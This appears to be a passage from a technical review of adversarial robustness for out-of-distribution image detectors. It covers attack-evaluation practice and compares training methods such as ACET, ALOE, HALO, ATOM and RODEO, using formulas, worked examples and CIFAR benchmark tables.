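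2. **Add steps and restarts.** Increase the number of steps until the AUROC stops falling, and choose the step size again each time. Then restart from several random points and keep the best perturbation for each image. A level curve does not prove that the attack is strong, because PGD may be stuck in the same way at 100 steps and at 1,000. For that reason, also increase the budget until the attack has to succeed. With no budget, every outlier should become acceptable and every normal image rejectable. The attack on the confidence-calibrated classifier failed this check, and the detector's apparent robustness at 8/255 is doubtful as a result.

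3. **Use several losses and keep the worst result for each input.** Run the detector's own score in a form whose gradient does not vanish, such as the log-odds. Add separate searches for each class, where the score has a maximum over classes, and at least one classification loss. In the experiments of Sehwag and colleagues on the adversarially trained classifier, the cross-entropy beat the logit gap on VOC12 photographs (54.9% against 50.3%) and lost to it on internet photographs (46.3% against 47.5%), so neither loss is always the right choice. If two attacks each fool a detector on 50 images out of 100 but share only 20 of them, an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on 80.

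AUROC is best computed once, from the lowest score that any attack reached on each normal image and the highest that any attack reached on each outlier. Averaging the results of different attacks hides the damage done by the strongest, because weak attacks raise the average without making the detector any safer. TriScore gives an example, although its ten attacks on a ResNet-50 classifier aimed only to cause a wrong label, not to change any detection score. The energy score's AUROC for telling the attacked images from clean ones averages 54.60%, but it is 73.49% under the single-step attack and 43.71% under a version of PGD with 100 steps.

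4. **Transfer attacks from other models.** Build perturbations on a different network, where the gradients work well, and test them on the detector. They should do less damage than a direct attack, since they use less information. Azizmalayeri and colleagues took single-step perturbations from seven other detectors and tested them on ATD. With both sides changed, its AUROC stayed between 86.5% and 92.8%, compared with 69.3% under the direct attack. The most damaging came from HAT, the network that supplies ATD's features. Had any of them brought the AUROC below 69.3%, the direct attack would have been at fault. Attacks that estimate gradients from the detector's outputs serve the same purpose when no similar network is available.

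5. **Compare the own-score attack with every proxy, image by image.** All the attacks need the same budget and the same definition of success. If a proxy reaches a higher detection score on some outlier than the own-score attack did, the own-score attack has failed to find the optimum for that outlier, even if it is stronger on average. The usual suspects are a vanishing gradient, a poor step size, an untried class or a step in the detector that the attack did not differentiate correctly. The evaluator should report the stronger result in the meantime, and can then restart the own-score attack from the image that the proxy found. If it keeps the best image along the way, it cannot end up with a worse one.

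## Choosing the attack used in training

An evaluator can run many attacks on a detector and keep the worst result for each image. Adversarial training repeats its attack on every batch, so the designer usually has to pick one objective in advance. Several well-known methods attack something other than the deployed detection score, though that score seems the natural choice. A direct test would train the same network twice, changing only the training attack's objective, and then attack both networks through the deployed score. None of the studies below did this, so the case for either choice rests on theory and indirect evidence.

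### The case for matching

Training against attacks on outliers involves three quantities. The inner search maximises an objective $J$, the weight update lowers a loss $L$, and the deployed detector uses a score $S$. If $\delta_J$ is the perturbation that maximises $J$, then

$$L(x+\delta_J) \le \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)$$

The training loss is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. It can become small while other perturbations within the budget still cause a high loss. Danskin's theorem doesn't justify training with the gradient at $\delta_J$, because the theorem concerns the gradient at the maximum of $L$, and $\delta_J$ may lie elsewhere.

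Setting $J = L$ removes this problem, but if $L$ ranks outputs differently from $S$, training concentrates on the perturbations that are worst for $L$, which may not be the ones that fool the detector. A fully matched method would rank outputs the same way under $J$, $L$ and $S$.

Training with an attack that isn't matched to the detector's score can still produce a robust detector. A weight update changes the network's output at many points, so lowering the loss at one perturbation often lowers it at others too. How often unmatched training produces a robust detector has to be determined by experiment.

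### Where uniform cross-entropy and the MSP disagree

ALOE's inner search on outliers maximises the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the softmax output. Suppose a three-class classifier gives the logits below for two allowed perturbations of an outlier.

| Logits | Probabilities | Cross-entropy to uniform | MSP | Entropy | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, −8) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.000003 | 4.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 4.69 |
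| (4, 0, 0) | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 2.70 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 4.04 |

ALOE's search would return the first perturbation, because one tiny probability dominates the average of the logarithms. An MSP detector with a threshold of 0.7 already rejects that image but accepts the second one, so training would update the weights on a harmless perturbation. For an energy detector, the same search finds the right perturbation. The attack that Chen and colleagues use to test MSP detectors lowers the entropy of outliers, so it would return the second perturbation. ALOE's training and test attacks therefore differ on outliers as well as on normal images.

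The mismatch partly corrects itself. Once training has pushed the cross-entropy at the first point below 2.70, the search moves to the second. A low worst-case cross-entropy also limits the MSP. Among outputs whose highest probability is $m$, the cross-entropy is smallest when the other classes share the rest equally:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\left(\log m + (K-1)\log\frac{1-m}{K-1}\right)$$

With three classes and $m = 0.7$, this cross-entropy is 1.38, compared with 1.10 for a uniform output. If training keeps the cross-entropy below 1.38 for every perturbation within the budget, none of them can raise the MSP to 0.7. Similarly, on normal images, a worst-case label loss of at most 0.35 keeps the probability of the true class, and hence the MSP, above 0.7.

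Training at realistic budgets does not come close to these values. HALO's CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classifies only about 48% of test images under attack at 8/255. On the others, the true class gets a probability of 0.5 or less, so the loss is at least 0.69 and the guarantee no longer applies. The choice of inner objective matters most here, where training cannot remove all the bad perturbations and has to work on some of them first.

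### The case against matching

The deployed score may be hard to optimise in the few steps that are practical during training, such as the ten in HALO's training search. An attack on the MSP can follow the wrong class, and its gradient almost vanishes when the classifier is confident. A smoother proxy could plausibly reach a higher detection score in those ten steps than an attack on the deployed score itself, but none of these studies compared how far two training objectives move the same score.

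The effect on clean accuracy is better documented, but only for adversarial training in general. In Chen and colleagues' experiments at 1/255, ALOE's accuracy on unattacked images was 93.89% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.08% for an ordinary classifier, and 71.62% on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.26%. Under a classification attack on CIFAR-10, ALOE's accuracy was 84.02%, compared with 25.38% for the ordinary classifier. Training with a search that maximises the label loss directly targets this robustness. A matched search on normal images looks for low confidence instead, so it might miss changes that produce confident wrong labels. Nobody has measured whether training with the matched search lowers clean accuracy more than training with the proxy, or protects labels less.

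In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) found that perturbing normal images to lower their energy score significantly degraded performance. This comes closest to a warning about matched attacks on normal images, but they give no figures and didn't compare the attack with another on the same images.

A designer may also want to change the score later. Training against one score could leave the others exposed, while a proxy that keeps the whole output stable might protect several. The best evidence for shared protection comes from Lyons Keenan and colleagues, who paired a single HALO network with seven scores and attacked the normal images. The AUROC was 76.80% with the MSP and between 77.72% and 78.17% with ODIN, OpenMax, energy and a generalised entropy. It was 74.49% with a score that compares an image's features with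 a stored pattern for its class, and lower still with the relative Mahalanobis distance. But they used the same entropy-style attack for all seven scores, and it suits some better than others. They also trained no comparison network against a single score, so whether matched training overfits to its score remains untested.

### Four methods side by side

The table compares four training methods. The oldest, ACET, comes from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). Botschen and colleagues' method is called adversarial outlier exposure. All four methods also train on labelled normal images, but the second column gives only the loss on outliers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

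| Method | Outer loss on outliers | Inner attack objective | Sides attacked | Test score | Test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | Log of the MSP | Log of the MSP | Outliers | MSP | Log of the MSP |
| ALOE | Cross-entropy to uniform | Label loss on normal images, cross-entropy to uniform on outliers | Both | MSP or ODIN | Cross-entropy to uniform on normal images, entropy on outliers |
| HALO | KL from clean output to uniform, plus KL between clean and attacked outputs | KL between clean and attacked outputs | Both | Generalised entropy by default | Cross-entropy to uniform |
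| Adversarial outlier exposure | Cross-entropy to uniform | Energy score | Outliers | MSP or energy | Cross-entropy to uniform |

Only in ACET do the outer loss, the inner attack, the test score and the test attack all rank inputs the same way. Hein and colleagues' formula for ACET uses the log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Lyons Keenan and colleagues' summary replaces this with the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which would make ACET another unmatched method.

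### ACET, ALOE and RATIO

Hein and colleagues proved that classifiers with the common ReLU activation become arbitrarily confident on almost any input when it is scaled far enough beyond the training data. Their training method, ACET, teaches the classifier to have low confidence on noise. Half of the noise images were training images with shuffled pixels and half were random, and they blurred both kinds. ACET searches around each noise image for the point with the highest MSP and then lowers the MSP there. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual 8/255.

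Hein and colleagues also trained a version with the same noise and loss but without the inner search. On CIFAR-10, both versions separated unattacked noise from normal images perfectly. Under a 200-step attack on the MSP of the noise images, the AUROC was 3.2% without the inner search and 99.9% with it. Matched training therefore worked against a stronger version of the attack used in training. Adding the search hardly changed the results on unattacked photographs, where the AUROC went from 97.8% to 98.1% for SVHN and from 85.0% to 85.2% for CIFAR-100. The test error was slightly lower with the search, 8.44% against 8.87%. The comparison isolates the effect of having an inner search, but it doesn't vary what that search maximises.

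ACET also changed the network's behaviour on normal images, which it never attacked in training. Hein and colleagues attacked test images from SVHN, this time with SVHN as the normal data. The average MSP on these images was 0.995 without the inner search and 0.369 with it. Low confidence helps a detector catch attacked images that the network misclassifies, but it also helps an attacker who wants the detector to reject house numbers it should accept.

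ALOE attacks normal images as well as outliers, and Chen and colleagues tested what each part adds. The table gives the MSP detector's AUROC, in per cent, averaged over six sets of outliers. The attack changes both normal images and outliers by up to 1/255.

| Normal images in training | Outliers in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 98.54 | 25.13 | 2.94 |
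| Attacked | None | 87.23 | 66.73 | 41.34 |
| Attacked | Clean | 97.76 | 78.39 | 53.80 |
| Attacked | Attacked (ALOE) | 98.34 | 91.26 | 61.20 |

The last two rows differ only in the search on outliers, which adds 12.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 on CIFAR-100. A training attack can therefore help a lot even when it doesn't match the test attack. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences in the table may be chance, but these gains are large. They varied which images were attacked in training but not the inner objectives, so the results don't show whether attacking the MSP itself would have helped more.

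RATIO, from *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), has the same training objective as ALOE but limits the $L_2$ norm of the perturbation, the square root of its summed squares, instead of the largest change to any pixel. Training on attacked outliers can also improve accuracy on normal images, whether or not those images are attacked. The proposed explanation is that this training stops irrelevant features from changing the classifier's confidence, and that the effect carries over to normal images. As evidence, a CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET, which attacks only outliers, kept 52.3% accuracy under an $L_2$ classification attack with a budget of 0.5. This counts in favour of proxies, since training against a search for high confidence on outliers also protected the labels of normal images.

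### HALO's derivation from TRADES

HALO adapts TRADES, an adversarial training method for classifiers. The theory behind TRADES starts with a classifier $f$ whose sign gives one of two labels, $y = \pm 1$. Its error under attack is the sum of its ordinary error and a boundary error, the share of inputs that it labels correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary. This suggests minimising

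$$\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x+\delta)/\lambda\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a decreasing function. The first term rewards correct labels on clean inputs. The second penalises perturbations that change the sign of $f$, and the constant $\lambda$ controls the balance.

A detector also sorts inputs into two groups, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues replace $f(x)$ with $S(x)-\tau$ and let $y$ be $+1$ for normal images and $-1$ for outliers. They use the negative entropy of the softmax output $p$ as $S$, and set $\phi(a) = e^{-a}$. The first term for an outlier is then $e^{S(x)-\tau}$. Minimising it maximises the entropy $H(p)$, which is the same as minimising the divergence of $p$ from the uniform distribution $U$, because $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U) = \log K - H(p)$.

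Up to this point the loss matches an entropy detector exactly. A matched inner search would then look for perturbations that move the entropy across the threshold. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead maximise $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta))$, as TRADES does for classifiers with many classes. They describe this as a heuristic that works well in practice, and note that equal outputs must have equal entropies. The loss on a normal image becomes

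$$-\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_\delta \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) + \gamma \cdot \text{helper term}$$

and the loss on an outlier, which enters the total with weight $\eta$, becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,U\big) + \beta \max_\delta \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Different outputs can also have equal entropies, so the KL search is a poor match on some normal images. Suppose the clean output is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). Swapping the first two probabilities changes the label and gives a divergence of 2.46, but leaves the entropy and the MSP unchanged. Flattening the output to one third each lowers the MSP to 0.33 but gives a divergence of only 0.70, so the KL search would select the swap.

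Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that, as training converges, the search effectively performs ID→OOD attacks on normal images and OOD→ID attacks on outliers. This is true for outliers, because any change to a uniform output makes it more confident, but the swap shows that it need not be true for normal images.

HALO is close to ALOE in the same limit. If the clean output on a normal image puts all its probability on the true class, the divergence equals the label loss at the attacked point, which is ALOE's inner objective for normal images. If the clean output on an outlier is uniform, the divergence equals ALOE's inner objective for outliers, the cross-entropy to uniform, minus the constant $\log K$. A better match between the training attack and the detector is therefore unlikely to explain HALO's advantage over ALOE.

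The helper term comes from HAT. Robust training tends to push decision boundaries further from the training images than the budget requires, which reduces clean accuracy. Suppose a perturbation $\delta$ makes an ordinary classifier label a cat image $x$ as a dog. The helper term trains the robust network to label $x+2\delta$ as a dog, while the other terms keep the label "cat" within the budget. Lyons Keenan and colleagues added the helper term because earlier work had found that more accurate classifiers tend to be better detectors.

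### One side or both: the toy experiment

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested whether both searches were needed, using points in a plane. Two squares contained the normal classes and two others contained the outliers. An attacker could move each coordinate by up to 1.5, and the squares were far enough apart for a perfect robust detector to exist. They trained four small networks: one without the KL search, one with it on normal points only, one with it on outliers only, and one with it on both. The detector compared the MSP with a threshold of 0.9.

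The network trained without a search handled every clean point correctly, but attacks succeeded against both the labels and the detector. Searching on only one side during training protected that side and left the other vulnerable. Only the network trained with both searches withstood every allowed perturbation.

The experiment changed only which sides the training attacked, so it isolates the effect of that choice. It provides less evidence about the choice of objective, because the MSP, the entropy and the cross-entropy to uniform all rank inputs in the same order when there are only two classes. The result also contrasts with RATIO's explanation of ACET, in which robustness spreads from outliers to normal images. A possible reason is that natural images and outliers may share many low-level features, whereas the outliers in this experiment occupied separate regions of the plane.

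### HALO's results and ablations

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared HALO with the best other robust method on each of six sets of outliers. HALO's average AUROC was 3.15 points higher on clean images, 8.99 under ID→OOD attacks, 6.79 under OOD→ID attacks and 5.44 when both sides were attacked. The exception was MNIST, where ATD led by 7 to 18 points.

HALO's lead over ALOE was much larger. ALOE averaged 53.1% under ID→OOD attacks and 59.0% under OOD→ID attacks, compared with 77.8% and 79.6% for HALO. Although ALOE trains on attacked outliers, it also did worse under both attacks than plain TRADES, which trains without outliers and averaged 57.6% and 60.5%. These comparisons change many things at once, because HALO has separate losses for clean and attacked images, a helper term and its own weights. It weights outliers at 2.0, whereas Chen and colleagues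 used 0.5 for ALOE. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that raising this weight improved HALO's AUROC in every attack setting.

Their ablation study is more informative. They chose most of the settings so that accuracy under a classification attack would be about equal. The table gives percentages on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | AUROC, clean | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both |
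|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 6 | 80.57 | 47.98 | 71.94 | 57.61 | 60.76 | 46.26 |
| HAT | 3 | 83.64 | 47.62 | 76.34 | 58.17 | 62.58 | 43.73 |
| HALO without helper | 6 | 83.40 | 47.10 | 90.21 | 75.73 | 77.88 | 58.83 |
| HALO | 3 | 84.22 | 47.55 | 92.04 | 77.62 | 80.17 | 60.41 |
| HALO with a second helper on outliers | 3 | 83.85 | 42.84 | 90.89 | 70.50 | 76.43 | 51.13 |

The outlier losses make the biggest difference. They are all that separates HALO without the helper from TRADES, since both use the same $\beta$, and they add about 18 points under ID→OOD attacks and 17 under OOD→ID attacks. Adding the helper to HALO gains about two more points, but $\beta$ also changed from 6 to 3, so the helper may not account for the whole gain. Adding a second helper term with the other weights unchanged made every result worse. Every row uses the same KL objective for its inner search,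 so the study does not test whether matching the attack to the detector's score helps.

Changing the balance between the two searches had a small effect. With $\beta$ set to 3 on normal images and 2 on outliers, the average AUROC was 77.99% under ID→OOD attacks and 80.42% under OOD→ID attacks. With $\beta$ set to 2 and 5 instead, the averages were 77.60% and 80.73%. Raising both weights to 6 improved robustness when the attack changed both normal images and outliers, but reduced it when the attack changed only one of them, probably because the clean AUROC had fallen.

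The gains depend heavily on the normal data. With German traffic signs as normal images and textures as outliers, HALO reached an AUROC of 94.25% when both were attacked. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, no method exceeded 50% under the same kind of attack. HALO averaged 30.05%, and TRADES trained without outliers averaged 30.04%. With AUROCs that far below 50%, the choice between these methods hardly matters at that attack budget.

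### Attacking the energy score during training

Botschen and colleagues attack the energy score in training. They generate about 10,000 synthetic outliers with a model trained on normal images and move each outlier by one sign step that raises its energy score. They then fine-tune an existing classifier for ten epochs with the usual outlier-exposure loss on the moved images. Their main experiments use a step of 0.5, which would be half the pixel range if pixels range from 0 to 1.

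The inner attack matches an energy detector, but the outer loss doesn't, because it subtracts the mean logit from the energy score. If the attack changes the logits from (1, 1, 1) to (3, 3, 3), the energy score rises from 2.10 to 4.10, but the loss stays at its minimum of 1.10 because the output is still uniform. The loss gradient is therefore zero, and the weight update does not undo the increase. If the mean logit stays fixed, however, the loss and the energy score rise and fall together, and training on the perturbed image does lower its energy score.

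Botschen and colleagues compared this training with ordinary outlier exposure and with a version that adds Gaussian noise to the outliers. The table gives the AUROC (in per cent) on unattacked images, averaged over eight sets of outliers.

| Outliers in training | Energy, CIFAR-10 | Energy, CIFAR-100 | MSP, CIFAR-10 | MSP, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.8 | 84.4 | 94.4 | 81.7 |
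| With Gaussian noise | 96.6 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 84.5 |
| With energy attack | 96.8 | 93.7 | 95.1 | 86.1 |

Noise alone accounts for most of the improvement with the energy score. Following the gradient adds another 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on CIFAR-100. The MSP gains 0.4 and 1.6 points over noise, so training against one score also helped the other, which is mild evidence against the worry about overfitting. Classification accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.5% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 74.8% on CIFAR-100. The noise differs from the attack in size as well as direction. The formula gives the noise a variance of 0.5, or a standard deviation of about 0.7, while the attack changes each value by exactly 0.5.

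Botschen and colleagues tested robustness by attacking the outliers with a single step that increases the cross-entropy to uniform. The energy detector's AUROC fell more slowly after adversarial outlier exposure than after ordinary outlier exposure, and it never fell to the level of random guessing. This shows that training on the energy attack helps against a different attack. It is weaker evidence about attacks on the energy score itself, because raising all the logits by the same amount does not change the cross-entropy. A multi-step attack on the energy score would test the weakness that the outer loss does not address.

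They also replaced the single training step with PGD, a stronger attack, and found that the single step consistently gave better results. With steps this large, a stronger search may move the outliers to places that have little to do with the test outliers. The result suggests that approximating the worst case more closely doesn't always improve detection. Because the experiment kept the energy score as the objective of the inner search, it cannot show whether another objective would have done better.

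## Evidence from likelihood-ratio models and trained background classes

In a classifier without a background class, the training loss and the detection score are separate, so the designer has to choose which one the training attack targets. This choice matters less with a background class or a binary discriminator, because the ordinary cross-entropy loss already contains the detection score. Four such methods, ATOM, RODEO, ATD and ProoD, train against input perturbations, but they match the deployed score to different degrees.

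### When cross-entropy already matches the score

An outlier in a background-class model has the correct label $K+1$, so its loss is

$$-\log p_{K+1}(x) = -\log\big(1-s_1(x)\big)$$

where $s_1$ is the probability outside the background class. The loss increases strictly with $s_1$. If the detector uses $s_1$, an attack that raises the ordinary training loss on outliers is therefore already an own-score attack, and the weight update lowers the same quantity.

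On a normal image with true class $y$, the loss has two parts:

$$-\log p_y(x) = -\log p(i|x) - \log p(y|x,i)$$

The first part rises as the image comes closer to rejection, since $p(i|x)$ is the network's $s_1$. The second rises as the classifier comes to prefer a wrong class, given that the image is in-distribution. An attack on the sum can do very well on the second part and leave the detector untouched. Suppose a model has two real classes, the true class is 1, and the detector accepts an image when $s_1$ is at least 0.5. Two perturbations might give these outputs:

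| Class 1, class 2, background | Loss | $-\log p(i\mid x)$ | $-\log p(y\mid x,i)$ | $s_1$ | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.95 | Accepts |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.85 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.15 | Rejects |

A search for the highest loss returns the first output. The ID→OOD attacker wants the second.

The gradients show how PGD ends up on the wrong path. The gradient of the loss is a sum over the rivals of the true class, each weighted by its current probability. If a cat image has 0.90 on "cat", 0.08 on "dog" and 0.02 on the background, the loss gradient is

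$$0.08\,(\nabla z_{\text{dog}} - \nabla z_{\text{cat}}) + 0.02\,(\nabla b - \nabla z_{\text{cat}})$$

so "dog" gets four times the weight of the background. An attack that lowers the log-odds of $s_1$ follows $\nabla b - 0.92\,\nabla z_{\text{cat}} - 0.08\,\nabla z_{\text{dog}}$ instead. The two attacks push the "dog" logit in opposite directions.

An attacker who needs a wrong label that nobody flags wants the first output in the table. In a background-class model, that attacker should raise $-\log p(y|x,i)$ while raising $\log p(i|x)$, which reverses the sign of the first part of the loss. The two gradients can differ greatly in size. When *TriScore* combines a label objective with a detection objective, it first scales each gradient to length one, so that the weight between them controls the trade-off regardless of their original sizes.

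The match on outliers no longer holds if the detector uses $s_2$, the highest probability among the real classes. Suppose one perturbation of an outlier gives the probabilities (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) and another gives (0.80, 0.02, 0.18), where the last entry is for the background class. The losses are 3.0 and 1.7, so the search picks the first. But $s_2$ is 0.48 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so with a threshold of 0.6, the detector rejects the first and accepts the second. With more classes, the search can pick a perturbation with an even lower $s_2$, because $s_2$ can be as low as $s_1/K$.

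The mismatch matters only while some perturbations still produce high losses. Since $s_2$ never exceeds $s_1$, training that pushes the worst-case $s_1$ on an outlier below 0.6 also keeps $s_2$ below 0.6. On normal images, both scores are at least $p_y$, so a worst-case loss under 0.69 keeps both above 0.5. On harder data, the networks do not reach such low worst-case losses, so the perturbations they learn to resist depend on which ones the search finds.

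A binary discriminator with output $D$ separates normal images from outliers and does not distinguish classes within either group. Its loss is $-\log D$ on normal images and $-\log(1-D)$ on outliers, and each is a strictly monotone function of the detection score. Ordinary adversarial training therefore matches the score on both normal images and outliers without any special design.

### ATOM and one-sided training

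Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, trained a background-class model against attacks on outliers only. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log p_{K+1}(x'+\delta)\right]$$

with $\lambda = 1$. PGD perturbs half of each batch of outliers, and the other half stays clean to preserve performance on unattacked inputs. The detector flags an image when $p_{K+1}$ reaches a threshold, so the search, the loss and the deployed score all agree on outliers. Normal images get no search at all, which avoids the mismatch in the table above but leaves that side unprotected.

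ATOM also uses the detection score to choose its training outliers, a step Chen and colleagues call outlier mining. Before each epoch, it draws 400,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, computes their background probabilities with the current network, and sorts them from lowest to highest. It then skips the first fraction $q$ of the list and trains on the next 100,000 images. For CIFAR-10, $q$ is 0.125, so ATOM skips the 50,000 images that look most in-distribution. These probably include near-copies of CIFAR pictures, and teaching the network to reject those would be harmful.

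The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over six sets of outliers. They wrote a separate attack for each detector. The corruption test applies 75 corruptions, such as blur or noise at various strengths, to each outlier and keeps the version that the detector scores as most in-distribution. All values are percentages, and FPR95 is computed with normal images as positives.

| Training | FPR95, clean | FPR95, corrupted | FPR95, attacked | AUROC, attacked |
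|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.66 | 56.25 | 99.94 | 0.34 |
| ACET | 12.28 | 66.93 | 74.45 | 78.05 |
| ATOM without mining | 2.65 | 42.28 | 44.31 | 68.64 |
| ATOM without attacks in training | 1.87 | 30.58 | 99.90 | 1.22 |
| ATOM | 1.69 | 25.26 | 20.55 | 88.94 |

Outlier exposure is one of the better detectors without attacks, but it accepts almost every attacked outlier. Mining without attacks in training fails just as badly against them, although it helps with corruptions. The adversarial search is therefore essential against PGD, and mining cuts the remaining errors by more than half.

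The rows for ACET and for ATOM without mining are close to a comparison of two matched methods. Both search on randomly chosen outliers, and each targets the score its own detector uses. ACET searches for a high maximum softmax probability and ATOM for a low background probability. ATOM without mining has the lower false positive rate under attack, but ACET has the higher AUROC, so which method is better depends on the metric. Matching the search to the detector evidently does not determine how robust the result will be.

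The explanation for mining is plausible, though only some of the numbers support it. Chen and colleagues argue that most auxiliary images are too easy for the network to learn much from them. They prove a version of this for normal data from a $d$-dimensional Gaussian and detectors that accept everything inside a ball. In one case, mining reduces the number of normal samples needed from order $d^{3/4}$ to order $\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 3{,}072$, the size of a CIFAR image, those are about 410 and 55, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

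On CIFAR-100, the choice of $q$ has the effect they describe. The false positive rate under attack is 68.32% with the hardest quarter of the outliers ($q=0$), 34.66% at $q=0.125$ and 62.66% with the easiest quarter ($q=0.75$). But on CIFAR-10, the easiest quarter gives 21.87%, which is nearly as good as the chosen setting and about half the 44.31% from random sampling. Avoiding near-copies of the training data may matter more there than finding hard outliers, but that would not explain why the hardest quarter alone, at 36.80%, also beats random sampling.

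Lyons Keenan and colleagues later tested ATOM by attacking its background probability in both directions at 8/255. The table shows their AUROC figures for CIFAR-10, averaged over six sets of outliers.

| Method | Clean | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
| TRADES | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 |
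| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

Training against attacks on outliers raised ATOM's AUROC under OOD→ID attacks to 65%, compared with 1% for outlier exposure. It did almost nothing to protect against attacks on normal images. When the attack changes both outliers and normal images, ATOM ranks nearly every outlier above nearly every normal image.

The comparison with TRADES is less favorable to matched training. TRADES trains without outliers, and its training attacks don't target the detection score, yet it comes within about four points of ATOM under OOD→ID attacks. ATOM's clean AUROC is almost 25 points higher, so the attack lowers it far more. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked ATOM through its own score but TRADES through their entropy-style proxy, so the comparison may favor TRADES, and a stronger attack on it could widen the gap. At a budget of 1/255, ATOM slightly outperformed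 even HALO under OOD→ID attacks, so one-sided training does well when the attack is small and perturbs only outliers.

ATOM's AUROC under attacks on outliers was 88.94% in its original evaluation and 64.6% in the later one. The two evaluations used different networks, auxiliary outliers and test sets, so the difference does not show that the first attack was weak. However, in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) report breaking two published defences with better-adapted attacks. Their comparison of methods credits ACET and ATOM with robustness only in brackets.

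### RODEO and the raw background logit

*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) also adversarially trains a classifier with a background class, but it defines the detector's score in two ways. The method description uses the raw logit of class $K+1$, whereas the caption of the overview figure uses the softmax probability of that class. The difference could change both the detector's decisions and the attack used to test it.

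The probability depends on the background logit relative to the class logits. Its log-odds form is $\log\sum_k e^{z_k} - b$, while a detector based on the raw logit uses $-b$ alone. Take two inputs to a model with two real classes:

| Input | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $b$ | $s_1$ | $-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −6 | 1 | 0.98 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

A looks more in-distribution under the probability $s_1$, because class 1 dominates the background, but B looks more in-distribution under the raw logit score $-b$. A threshold of 0.8 on $s_1$ accepts A and rejects B, and a threshold of −0.5 on $-b$ accepts B and rejects A.

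Cross-entropy training alone does not fix this, because adding the same number to all $K+1$ logits changes $b$ but not the loss. How freely $b$ can change depends on the optimiser. For each image, the gradients of the loss with respect to the logits sum to zero, so plain gradient descent on the last layer preserves the sum of its weight vectors. Weight decay shrinks that sum towards zero, and the logits of any input then add up to about zero, as they do for both inputs in the table. If there is only one normal class, $z_1 \approx -b$, the log-odds are about $-2b$, and the two scores rank inputs the same way. With two or more normal classes, the scores can rank inputs differently, as they do for A and B.

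This also affects the training search. An attack on $-\log p_{K+1}$ can succeed by raising the "truck" logit far enough without changing the background logit $b$. That perturbation fools a detector based on the probability, but one based on the raw logit still rejects the image. If RODEO's detector uses the raw logit, its training search attacks only a proxy for the detector's score, even on outliers, and an evaluation should attack $-b$ directly.

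RODEO is new mostly in how it makes its training outliers. It starts from the names of the normal classes and finds related words. For "screw" it might find "nail", and it also adds flawed versions such as "broken screw". A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, then turns normal images into pictures that match those words. Filters remove words and pictures that are too close to the normal classes. Mirzaei and colleagues report gains of up to 50% in AUROC over earlier methods under attack. Because the outliers change along with the rest of the method, these gains are not evidence for either choice of score.

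They support their choice of outliers with a simple likelihood-ratio model. Normal data come from a Gaussian centred at zero, test outliers from one centred at $a$, and training outliers from one centred at $a'$, all with variance one in every direction. The attacker can move an input by up to $\varepsilon$. The ideal score is linear in the input and increases strictly with the likelihood ratio between normal data and training outliers.

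With $\|a\| = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, training on outliers centred exactly at $a$ gives an error rate under attack of 6.7% for both normal inputs and outliers. If the training outliers lie in the same direction at a distance of 6, the decision boundary moves from 2 to 3. Almost no normal inputs cross it, but 31% of the attacked test outliers do, so the average error rate rises to about 16%.

That increase comes from the threshold, and setting the threshold on normal data would avoid it, since the ranking depends only on the direction of $a'$. Changing the threshold can't correct an error in that direction. If the training outliers lie 60 degrees away from the test outliers, the AUROC with both sides attacked falls from 98% to 76%. The attack follows the detector's exact score in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from which outliers are used for the denominator of the ratio.

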